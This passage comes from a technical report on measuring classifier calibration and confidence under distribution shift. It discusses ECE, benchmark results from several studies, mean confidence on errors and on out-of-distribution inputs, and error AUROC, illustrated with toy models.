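If a model starts out underconfident, a shift can improve its ECE while making its predictions worse, because accuracy drops towards the model's confidence. Hekler and colleagues observed this on ImageNet-V2 with their three newer, underconfident image networks, whose ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 although they made more mistakes. The ECE of the three older networks in the comparison, which were not underconfident to begin with, rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

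Recalibrating a network that is underconfident on clean data removes the underconfidence that would have offset the overconfidence caused by the shift. For EVA, one of the newer networks, temperature scaling lowered ECE on clean images but raised it on heavily corrupted ones, by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. ECE alone shows this reversal but doesn't explain it. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy does, because raising confidence helps an underconfident model and harms an overconfident one.

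The initial underconfidence may come more from the training than from the network's design. When Hekler and colleagues retrained two of the newer designs on photographs of skin lesions, ECE again rose with the error rate as corruption increased.

### The 2019 benchmark

The best-known large test of calibration under shift is the one by Ovadia and colleagues from 2019. Its networks are small and old by current standards, but many later studies follow its design. It compared seven ways of producing confidence:

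- The plain network uses its maximum softmax probability.
- Temperature scaling corrects the plain network with unshifted validation data.
- An ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the probabilities over many such runs.
- Stochastic variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight, instead of one value, and averages over draws from these ranges.
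- Two cheaper methods apply dropout or variational inference to the last layer only.

The main image tests used a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues tested each network on 80 corrupted versions of its test set, made by applying 16 types of corruption at five intensities. For the ad-click test, they used 37 million records of whether people clicked on an online advertisement, and created a shift by replacing some categorical entries with random ones. They also trained a text model on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on ten others. They called the second ten topics shifted data, but in this report's terminology those topics are OOD, so ECE cannot be computed on them.

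The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for four of the methods, as quartiles over the corrupted test sets. It includes the Brier score, the squared error over all the class probabilities, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Lower is better for both metrics.

| Method | ECE, 25th percentile | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile | Brier, 25th percentile | Brier, median | Brier, 75th percentile |
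|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.349 | 0.633 |

Temperature scaling reduced the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049, so a correction fitted to clean images still helped on most corrupted ones. It helped much less at the 75th percentile, where ECE was still 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling applies the same correction however severe the corruption is, whereas an ensemble's averaged confidence falls on images where its members disagree.

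The best method depends on the metric. Dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble, 0.034 against 0.037, but the ensemble had a better median Brier score, 0.299 against 0.349. At the 25th percentile, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble, 0.022 against 0.031, but a much worse Brier score, 0.227 against 0.165. The ensemble was also the most accurate method under shift, which improves the Brier score but does not by itself improve ECE. On ImageNet, dropout had a lower median ECE than the plain network, 0.043 against 0.102, but a worse median Brier score, 0.754 against 0.733.

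The corrupted test set at one method's 25th percentile may differ from the one at another's, so the table of quartiles does not compare the methods on the same images. Ovadia and colleagues also plot the results for each corruption intensity, and these plots show that the ensemble's advantage in ECE grows as the corruption gets stronger.

On the ad-click data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113, and it also worsened the Brier score. The ensemble didn't improve ECE either, at 0.100, though it had the best median Brier score. On rotated and translated handwritten digits, variational inference did best under strong shift despite having the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set, but it was hard to apply to larger problems.

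Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong shift, so the ensemble's advantage on images did not come from its size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

### Whether good calibration carries over

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually lead to better calibration under shift. But two years later, Minderer and colleagues studied 180 image models from 16 families and found that, across families, the models that were best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images were also the best calibrated on several natural shifts.

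Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared methods applied to the same kind of network, while Minderer and colleagues compared networks that differed greatly in design, training data and accuracy. The most accurate designs kept more of their accuracy under shift, which limits how far the confidence gap can grow.

The satellite-image results support the more pessimistic view. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 networks by ECE on clean images and again under cloud at severity 3. The rank correlation was 0.07, close to zero. The rankings at severities 3 and 5 had a correlation of 0.72, so the order under cloud was not random, but the ranking on clean images did not predict it.

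Sampling noise may explain part of this. The networks had similar ECEs on clean images, averaging 0.034 for those pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.038 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Because these differences are small and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images, noise could easily change how the networks rank on clean images. Even so, a clean ranking that cannot separate the networks does not help in choosing one to use under shift.

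### What helps under natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on natural shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, whose data included mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides from hospitals with different staining, retinal images from different countries and wildlife photographs from different camera locations. They combined five training methods with ten recalibration variants, and measured ECE and the Brier score on familiar and shifted data.

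After recalibration, none of the training methods designed to improve calibration consistently did better than ordinary training. Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with a penalty on very confident predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of the tasks it halved the ECE of ordinary training. Label smoothing replaces the certain labels used in training with slightly uncertain ones.

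Adding a few unrelated, out-of-distribution (OOD) images to the recalibration data was the most effective step for single models. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures for every task, including the medical ones, and added about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. A texture has no correct class, so they gave each one a target that spreads the probability evenly over all the classes. They then fitted the temperature to the combined set as usual.

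The mathematics of temperature scaling explains much of why photographs of textures can improve confidence estimates on mammograms. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the loss on an image with an evenly spread target always falls as the temperature rises. Adding such images can therefore only raise the fitted temperature. This makes the model less confident on every input, which reduces the confidence gap wherever a shift has made it overconfident.

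This explanation also implies that calibration should worsen on familiar data, where the original temperature was already about right. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of the eight tasks, especially with the added textures. More elaborate recalibration methods did not avoid it. Under shift, methods that used the textures differed significantly from those that did not, but methods within each group did not differ significantly from one another. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

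Lehmann and colleagues found the same trade-off with a different technique. They replaced the last layer of their networks with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents uncertainty about the function it has learned. This roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Ordinary temperature scaling fitted to clean images had almost no effect under cloud at severity 3, where the average ECE of the satellite-pretrained networks was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

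Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers adapted from foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method they used. A comparison of network sizes indicated that the improvement came from pretraining, not from larger size. Recalibration with textures still helped, and temperature scaling with textures gave the best calibration averaged over familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks.

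Pretraining on images from the same field did not give extra protection against miscalibration in the satellite tests. Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a higher average ECE than those pretrained on everyday photographs in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. Both groups were pretrained, so this result does not contradict the benefit of foundation models. The networks in the two groups also differed in design and size, so Lehmann and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the pretraining images alone.

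Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembling three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data under every recalibration strategy they tried. Ensembles of adapted foundation models gave the best results overall. Under shift, applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging always gave a lower ECE than applying it to the finished ensemble. On familiar data, scaling the finished ensemble gave the lower ECE on five tasks.

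Averaging the probabilities of an ensemble's members never gives a confidence above the members' average confidence, and it gives a lower one whenever the members predict different classes. If the members are already calibrated, averaging lowers confidence further, which is useful under shift. Fitting a temperature afterwards on unshifted data cancels this reduction. Adding textures also lowers confidence, so combining it with averaging can lower confidence too far. This may explain why adding textures often made ensembles worse, even on shifted data.

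A study that reports ECE only on shifted data can make a generally underconfident model look robust. Studies should report results on familiar and shifted data side by side. The choice between two models then depends on how often the shift is likely to occur.

### When the shifted data have no labels

Without labels, an evaluator can compute a model's mean confidence and count how often it predicts each class, but cannot compute its accuracy. An evaluator who uses mean confidence to estimate accuracy assumes that the model is calibrated, and the error of this estimate equals the confidence gap.

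Several methods try to estimate accuracy less directly from confidence values. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence. This method uses labelled familiar data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs above it equals the model's accuracy. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of new inputs above the same threshold. In tests on corrupted images, newly collected data and unfamiliar subgroups, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

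Toy model B shows how this can fail. It is right on 60% of the known-class inputs, with confidence 0.99 when right and 0.85 when wrong, so any threshold between the two fits. The five OOD inputs all have confidence 0.90. A threshold of 0.88 gives an estimated accuracy of 100% on them, while a threshold of 0.95 gives the true value of 0%. Real confidence values are more spread out, which narrows the choice of threshold, but errors on new data may still lie above the chosen threshold.

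Another method, difference of confidences, fits a regression that relates changes in mean confidence to changes in accuracy. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes fitting it to labelled samples that imitate the expected shift. If accuracy fell by two points for each one-point fall in confidence in those samples, a five-point fall in confidence on new data would suggest a ten-point fall in accuracy. The quality of the estimate depends on how closely the samples match the actual shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Guillory and colleagues found confidence-based estimates of accuracy to be less reliable under natural shifts.

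Other estimates depend on an explicit assumption about what has changed. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. The evaluator can then give more weight to labelled examples from the original data that resemble the new data, and compute accuracy or ECE with these weights. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume covariate shift.

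Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose a test for a lung disease flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and in a new month it flags 41% of all patients. If s is the share who are sick, then 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.41, so s = 0.30. We can then estimate the test's accuracy for that month without new labels, as 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.83.

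The same 41% could have another cause, such as a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look diseased. The calculation would then be wrong, and we could not tell from the count of flagged patients. The type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data, according to *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026).

Estimating calibration directly does not avoid the problem. Moreo proves that three tasks are equivalent when there are two classes: calibrating a classifier on unlabelled shifted data, estimating how common each class is, and predicting the classifier's accuracy. A perfect method for any one of them would also solve the other two. For example, if a method could find the share of positive cases in any group of inputs, applying it to all inputs with the same score would give the calibrated probability for that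 score.

A small labelled sample is therefore very useful, because it is enough to estimate the confidence gap. Suppose a model's mean confidence on 100,000 new images is 0.85, and an expert labels a random 400 of them and finds that 260 predictions are correct. The accuracy is then 0.65, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.05, and the gap is 0.20 with nearly the same margin. Since ECE cannot be smaller than the gap, the model's ECE on the new data is very probably at least 0.15. Four hundred labels are too few for an accurate reliability diagram with many bins, but enough to show that this model is seriously overconfident.

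## Average confidence on errors and on unfamiliar inputs

Confident mistakes do the most harm, so a natural check is to collect a model's wrong predictions and average their confidence. This gives the mean confidence on errors:

mean confidence on errors = (sum of the confidences of all wrong predictions) / (number of wrong predictions)

The mean OOD confidence is the same average over a set of OOD inputs:

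mean OOD confidence = (sum of the confidences on all OOD inputs) / (number of OOD inputs)

Papers often call the OOD average mean maximum confidence, or MMC. They usually treat a lower value as better for both statistics. For the three toy models, the averages are:

| Model | Mean confidence on errors | Mean OOD confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.20 |

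Model C has the lowest average confidence on both errors and OOD inputs, but only its low OOD confidence is a strength. That confidence, 0.20, is lower than any it gives to inputs from known classes. Its confidence on correct answers is only 0.32, even lower than on errors, so a user who trusted its more confident predictions on known classes would be choosing its errors.

### The 2016 results

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both averages in 2016, next to the AUROC for each detection task. The table shows their results on errors for three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

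| Test set | Share of predictions wrong | Mean confidence on errors | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

The two statistics rank the tasks in opposite orders. The MNIST network is the worst of the three by mean confidence on errors but the best by error AUROC. Error AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random error. It can be high even when confidence on errors averages 86%, if nearly all the correct answers have even higher confidence.

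The best-known out-of-distribution result in "A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" comes from an MNIST digit classifier. When given random Gaussian noise, the network had an average confidence of 91% in the digit it predicted. The AUROC for separating noise from real digits was still 90%, because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

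Lower mean confidence on a set of unfamiliar images doesn't always mean that the network distinguishes them better from familiar ones, even when the network and the familiar images stay the same. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes and 77% on noise, but its OOD AUROC was 95% for the scenes and 97% for the noise. This can happen when confidence varies more within one set. Some scenes may get very low confidence, which lowers the average, while others get as much as familiar images do.

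The highest average confidence in the paper, 93%, came from a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. This confidence may be justified. The inputs are shifted, but words in weblogs are still nouns and verbs, so many of the confident labels could have been right.

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax confidence "viewed in isolation can be misleading" but is still useful for comparing inputs. Later papers often repeated the alarming averages but left out the comparison between inputs. For example, *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee et al., 2017) cites the 91% figure as evidence of overconfidence.

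### Confidence far from the training data

The OOD average became a standard measure in research on how networks behave far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common kind of network, confidence there approaches 1. A ReLU network is built from units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The argument goes as follows:

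1. As long as the same units stay active, the network's logits are linear functions of the input. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.
2. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number α, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it.
3. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The logit with the highest rate pulls away from the others without limit, and softmax turns the widening gap into a confidence that approaches 1.

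If a two-class network's logits differ by 0.5α in the outer region, its confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5α)), which is 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 10. With a temperature of 10, confidence still reaches 0.993, but only at α = 100.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. A more important limit is that pixel values have a maximum, so images cannot move infinitely far away. The theorem also applies only to ReLU networks, which *Exactness at Inference* (2026) says people often overlook. The theorem does not formally cover the 91% average confidence on noise, because that MNIST network used a smoother type of unit.

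To lower confidence on unfamiliar images, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised the network for being confident about them. In a stronger version, they also searched near each noise image for the variant that made the network most confident, and penalised its confidence there. The table gives the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks on out-of-distribution (OOD) images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and "adversarial noise" is noise altered to make the network as confident as possible.

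| OOD images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Noise added, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Both methods reduced confidence on plain noise to 0.100, the lowest possible value for ten classes, but neither made any real difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. A mean OOD confidence is therefore not very informative unless the paper names the OOD images and says whether the network was trained on similar ones.

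Lee and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they trained a CIFAR-10 network to make low-confidence predictions on images of house numbers. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, this training raised the share of house-number images rejected from 13.7% to 99.8%. On two collections of photographs not used in training, it lowered the share rejected from 13.6% to 9.9% and from 14.0% to 10.5%.

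Another approach treats the network's weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, used the Laplace approximation, which puts a bell-shaped distribution around each trained weight and averages the predictions over it. They proved that in two-class networks this keeps confidence below a limit less than 1, however far the input moves away. Applying it to the last layer alone is enough. Their CIFAR-10 results for four methods, with SVHN as the OOD set, are:

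| Method | Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 | Mean OOD confidence | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.971 | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.954 | 0.546 | 0.961 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.928 | 0.459 | 0.964 |
| Laplace, all layers (Kronecker-factored) | 0.865 | 0.430 | 0.948 |

The all-layer method had the lowest mean OOD confidence but also the lowest OOD AUROC. It also lowered confidence on familiar images more than any other method in the table. Temperature scaling cut mean OOD confidence by 0.079 but hardly changed the AUROC. If a paper reported only mean OOD confidence, the all-layer method would seem best.

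A confidence limit below 1 can still be too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that the limit need not equal an even split between classes, which would express complete uncertainty. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that last-layer methods ignore uncertainty about the features that earlier layers compute.

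Ulmer and Cinà (2021) proved a broader negative result in *Know Your Limits*. Under mild conditions, a ReLU classifier's uncertainty settles at a fixed level as one feature of an input keeps growing, and the same holds for ensembles. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such models cannot reliably detect OOD inputs.

Researchers still report average confidence on OOD inputs, but usually with other measures. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports it alongside AUROC and plots histograms of confidence on OOD images. One of its tests counts corrupted CIFAR images as OOD and treats lower confidence as better. But these are shifted inputs that still have correct answers, so a model would be underconfident if its average confidence on them fell below its accuracy.

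### What a perfectly calibrated model scores on its errors

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors, since one in ten of its predictions at confidence 0.9 is wrong. So to judge a model's mean confidence on errors, we need to know what that mean would be for a calibrated model.

If a model is calibrated, a prediction with confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c. The expected share of errors among all predictions is then the average of 1 − c, written E[1 − c]. Each prediction adds its confidence c to the errors' total with probability 1 − c, so the average contribution is E[c(1 − c)]. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the calibrated reference value:

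reference value = E[c(1 − c)] / E[1 − c]

Suppose a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, 50 with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.5. It gets 5 wrong at 0.9 and 25 wrong at 0.5, so its accuracy is 70%. Its mean confidence on errors is (5 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.5) / 30 = 0.57.

Suppose another calibrated model gives all 100 predictions a confidence of 0.9. Its accuracy is 90%, and its mean confidence on the 10 errors is 0.9. This model is more accurate and equally well calibrated, yet it looks much worse on this statistic. High mean confidence on errors therefore does not by itself show that a model is overconfident.

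For a calibrated model, mean confidence equals accuracy, so the formula can be rewritten as

reference value = accuracy − (variance of confidence) / (1 − accuracy)

In the 70% case, the variance is 0.04, and 0.70 − 0.04/0.30 is again 0.57. Because the variance cannot be negative, a calibrated model's mean confidence on errors never exceeds its accuracy, and the two are equal only when every prediction has the same confidence. The reference value can lie anywhere between 1/K and the accuracy, depending on how widely the confidence varies.

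If mean confidence on errors is higher than accuracy, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the model is miscalibrated. If it is lower, the model may or may not be calibrated. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported mean confidence on errors for nine image and text classifiers, and in every case it was below the accuracy. On MNIST, for example, it was 86% against an accuracy of 98.3%. A calibrated classifier could have produced any of the nine values, so they do not by themselves prove that softmax confidence is too high, which Guo and colleagues established using ECE.

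An evaluator can estimate the reference value for a real model by putting the model's own confidences into the formula. The results for the toy models show why the number of errors matters as well:

| Model | Mean confidence on errors | Reference value | Errors made | Errors expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.34 | 4 | 6.6 |

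Model B's mean confidence on errors is almost exactly its reference value, the mean expected from a calibrated model with the same confidences. Model B is still badly overconfident, because it made four errors when a calibrated model would be expected to make fewer than one. Model C is underconfident on average, but its mean confidence on errors is above its reference value because its errors are concentrated among its more confident predictions. The reference value corrects a false impression of what the mean should be, but comparing the two does not test calibration.

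*When Confidence Fails* (2026), a paper on medical uses of language models, defines overconfidence as a tendency to give incorrect predictions high confidence, and equates this with confidence exceeding accuracy. The two are different, because a calibrated model with 90% accuracy can have high confidence on its errors even though its average confidence matches its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by defining overconfidence as the gap between average confidence and accuracy over all questions, including those answered correctly.

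The reference value is simpler for OOD inputs. No prediction can be correct, so calibrated confidence would be 0, but the maximum softmax probability cannot be lower than 1/K. A high mean confidence on OOD inputs therefore always means that the confidence values are faulty, unlike a high mean confidence on errors. These faulty values may still do little harm if the system only uses them to rank inputs.

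### Other ways the averages mislead

Both averages leave out correct answers, so a classifier that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly gets the best possible score on each. Something similar happens with real networks. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tested two-class models and found that some settings of ReLU networks produced moderate probabilities on OOD inputs, but these networks had learned badly and did poorly on familiar data.

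Raising the temperature lowers average confidence on both errors and OOD inputs. If model B divides its remaining probability evenly among the other nine classes, a temperature of 6 lowers its confidence from 0.85 to 0.18 on errors and from 0.90 to 0.19 on OOD inputs. Both averages are now better than model C's. But model B's confidence on correct answers has also fallen, from 0.99 to 0.26, and the order of the three groups is unchanged, so the model is no better at identifying difficult inputs.

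The lowest possible mean confidence on errors depends on the number of classes, and is 0.5 for two classes but only 0.01 for a hundred. The two-class film-review classifier tested by Hendrycks and Gimpel had a mean confidence on errors of 74%, compared with 66% for the CIFAR-100 network. However, the CIFAR-100 figure lies 66% of the way from its minimum to 1, while the film-review figure lies only 48% of the way. Comparisons between tasks should at least state the minimum.

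Average confidence on errors is calculated over each model's own errors, so it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model makes 90 errors with confidence 0.5 and 10 with confidence 0.9, for a mean of 0.54. If an update corrects the 90 less confident errors and changes nothing else, the mean rises to 0.90. To avoid this, an evaluator can compare two models on the inputs that both get wrong. In this example, the old and new versions both average 0.90 on those inputs. Average confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs does not have this problem, because every model is tested on the same inputs.

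An accurate model also makes few errors, so its average confidence on them comes from a small sample. The MNIST network's 86% is averaged over about 169 wrong answers out of 10,000, and the average for a rare but important subgroup may include only a handful.

A moderate average confidence can hide very confident errors. The mean over 100 errors is 0.55 if they all have confidence 0.55, but also if 90 have confidence 0.5 and 10 have confidence 1.0. A system that acts automatically on predictions with confidence above 0.95 would act on none of the errors in the first case and ten in the second.

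### What the averages are good for, and what to report with them

Despite these problems, both averages show how high the confidence values are, which AUROC does not. This matters when people read the values directly or when a system uses a fixed threshold. If a diagnostic program reports 91% confidence on a blank scan, a doctor may believe it, even if real scans usually get 97%. The OOD average also makes it easy to spot a model that is almost certain about noise.

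The averages are most informative when an evaluator tracks one model over time or across increasing levels of corruption, with the temperature held fixed. The evaluator should report accuracy and the number of errors alongside the mean confidence on errors, because a change in either can change the mean.

The most useful figure to report alongside average confidence on errors is average confidence on correct answers. *Histo-MExNet* (Taufik, Arafath and colleagues, 2026), a study of breast-tissue images, defines both, under the names "Correct Confidence" and "Wrong Confidence". For the toy models, the average on correct answers minus the average on errors is 0 for A, 0.14 for B and −0.06 for C, so model C's confidence is higher on average when it is wrong. For OOD inputs, the matching figure is the mean confidence on familiar inputs. These differences still depend on the temperature and do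 not show how widely the confidence values are spread.

A histogram shows the spread of confidence, and it should have separate curves for correct answers, errors and OOD inputs, with the same horizontal axis for every model. Taufik and colleagues trained networks on images at one magnification and plotted the networks' results on images at another. For one network, the distributions for right and wrong predictions overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could have separated them.

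The third addition is the share of errors above a stated confidence, such as 0.9, which measures the dangerous cases directly. The evaluator should choose the threshold before seeing the results, preferably the one that the deployed system will use, and should also state the denominator. Lehmann and colleagues counted wrong predictions with confidence above 0.9 on corrupted satellite images whose internal representation had moved more than the median amount. These made up about 14% of all test images for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on everyday photographs. The percentages would be higher if the denominator were the number of errors.

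A count of zero high-confidence errors also needs careful interpretation, because the sample of errors may be small. Taufik and colleagues found no errors above 80% confidence for their best network, and suggest that predictions above that level can be accepted with high trust. The network was 97% accurate on 1,582 test images, so it made only about 48 errors. Even if 6% of such errors had confidence above 80% in the long run, a sample of 48 would contain none about one time in twenty. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, at the same four magnifications, so the result does not show that the threshold would be safe on slides from another laboratory.

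## AUROC for telling errors from correct answers

The error AUROC measures how well confidence separates a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. To calculate it, an evaluator pairs every correct prediction with every wrong one and counts how often the correct one has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half:

error AUROC = (pairs where the correct prediction has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (number correct × number wrong)

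AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random error. It is 1 when every correct prediction has higher confidence than every error, and random confidence values would give 0.5. Below 0.5, errors tend to have higher confidence than correct predictions.

Each toy model made six correct and four wrong predictions on the known classes, which gives 24 pairs:

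| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Pairs in the right order | Ties | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 24 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.85 | 24 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A, whose ECE is 0, does no better than chance, while model B has a perfect AUROC despite having the worst ten-bin ECE. Model C's confidence would separate correct answers from errors as well as model B's if users reversed its ranking, but they would need labelled data to learn that. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance whether higher or lower scores mean more confidence.

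Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 classifiers on ImageNet and found error AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. On CIFAR-10 the values were between 0.92 and 0.94. Psychologists measure how well people's confidence separates their right and wrong answers with gamma, a closely related statistic that equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when there are no ties. Converted to AUROC, typical human results are 0.6 to 0.75, although the tasks were different and Galil and colleagues call the comparison somewhat unfair.

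### The ROC curve

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which describes a system that accepts predictions with confidence above a threshold and rejects the rest. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of correct predictions accepted (vertical axis) against the share of errors accepted (horizontal axis). As the threshold falls, the curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the system accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything.

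A model with five predictions shows why the area equals the count over pairs:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

As the threshold falls, each of the three correct predictions raises the curve by 1/3, and each of the two errors moves it right by 1/2. The curve is at height 2/3 when it reaches the error at 0.80 and at height 1 when it reaches the error at 0.60. The area is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 ≈ 0.83.

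The height of the curve at an error is the share of correct predictions with higher confidence than that error, so the area is the average of these shares over all errors. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so counting pairs gives the same answer. Tied predictions produce a sloping line, which adds half the area that a correct ranking would.

Model B's ROC curve rises straight to the top left corner and then runs along the top. Model A's is a single diagonal line, and model C's runs along the bottom before it rises. Some papers treat errors as the class to detect and use uncertainty as the score instead of confidence. This reverses both the labels and the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

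### Only the order of the confidences counts

Applying a strictly increasing function to every confidence, such as halving or squaring it, preserves the order and any ties, so every pair has the same outcome and the AUROC does not change. If model B gave confidence 0.12 to its correct predictions and 0.11 to its errors, its error AUROC would still be 1.0, but its ten-bin ECE would rise from 0.346 to 0.484.

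This makes AUROC suitable for scores that are not probabilities, such as the difference between the two largest logits. But the change of scale must be the same for every prediction, and temperature scaling does not quite meet this condition when there are three or more classes.

### What a high AUROC leaves open

An AUROC of 1.0 does not show whether answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. One is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95, so its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. The other is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong, so its ECE is 0.4 and its AUROC is 1.0.

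An investor who can skip trades could follow the 40%-accurate model only when its confidence is 0.6 and never be wrong. With the other model, every trade has a 5% risk of failure. Galil and colleagues add that a weather forecaster who must give a probability for every day cannot skip the hard cases and needs calibrated values instead.

AUROC also does not depend on how many errors there are. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) describes this as invariance to base rates. Suppose two models have the same ROC curve, and at one point on that curve each accepts 80% of its correct predictions and 10% of its errors. On 10,000 inputs, a model with 99% accuracy would accept 7,920 correct predictions and 10 errors, so 0.1% of its accepted predictions would be wrong. A model with 70% accuracy would accept 5,600 correct predictions and 300 errors, so 5.1% would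 be wrong.

Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which, unlike AUROC, depends on the number of errors. With errors as the class to detect, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of errors that the system flags. Random scores give an AUPR equal to the model's error rate. A higher AUPR can therefore come from better detection or from more errors, as *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out, so AUPR does not solve the problem.

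The area covers every threshold, including ones that nobody would use. Imagine two models that each make 100 errors and have an AUROC of 0.95:

- One gives five of its errors higher confidence than any correct answer, and the other 95 errors lower confidence than any correct answer.
- The other gives all its errors lower confidence than 95% of its correct answers, but higher confidence than the remaining 5%.

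A user who cannot tolerate any errors could set a threshold that accepts 95% of the second model's correct answers. No threshold would work for the first model, because its most confident predictions are all wrong. The first model is better for a user who wants to keep every correct answer, since that user would accept five errors instead of 100.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) distinguishes research comparisons, where the threshold and how serious each kind of mistake is are usually unknown, from deployment, where developers can estimate them. AUROC is more useful for research comparisons. A developer who knows the required accuracy can directly measure coverage, the share of inputs the model can answer at that accuracy. Galil and colleagues found that EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network, could not exceed 95% accuracy on ImageNet at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM,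 a less accurate vision transformer, exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

### Two models, two sets of errors

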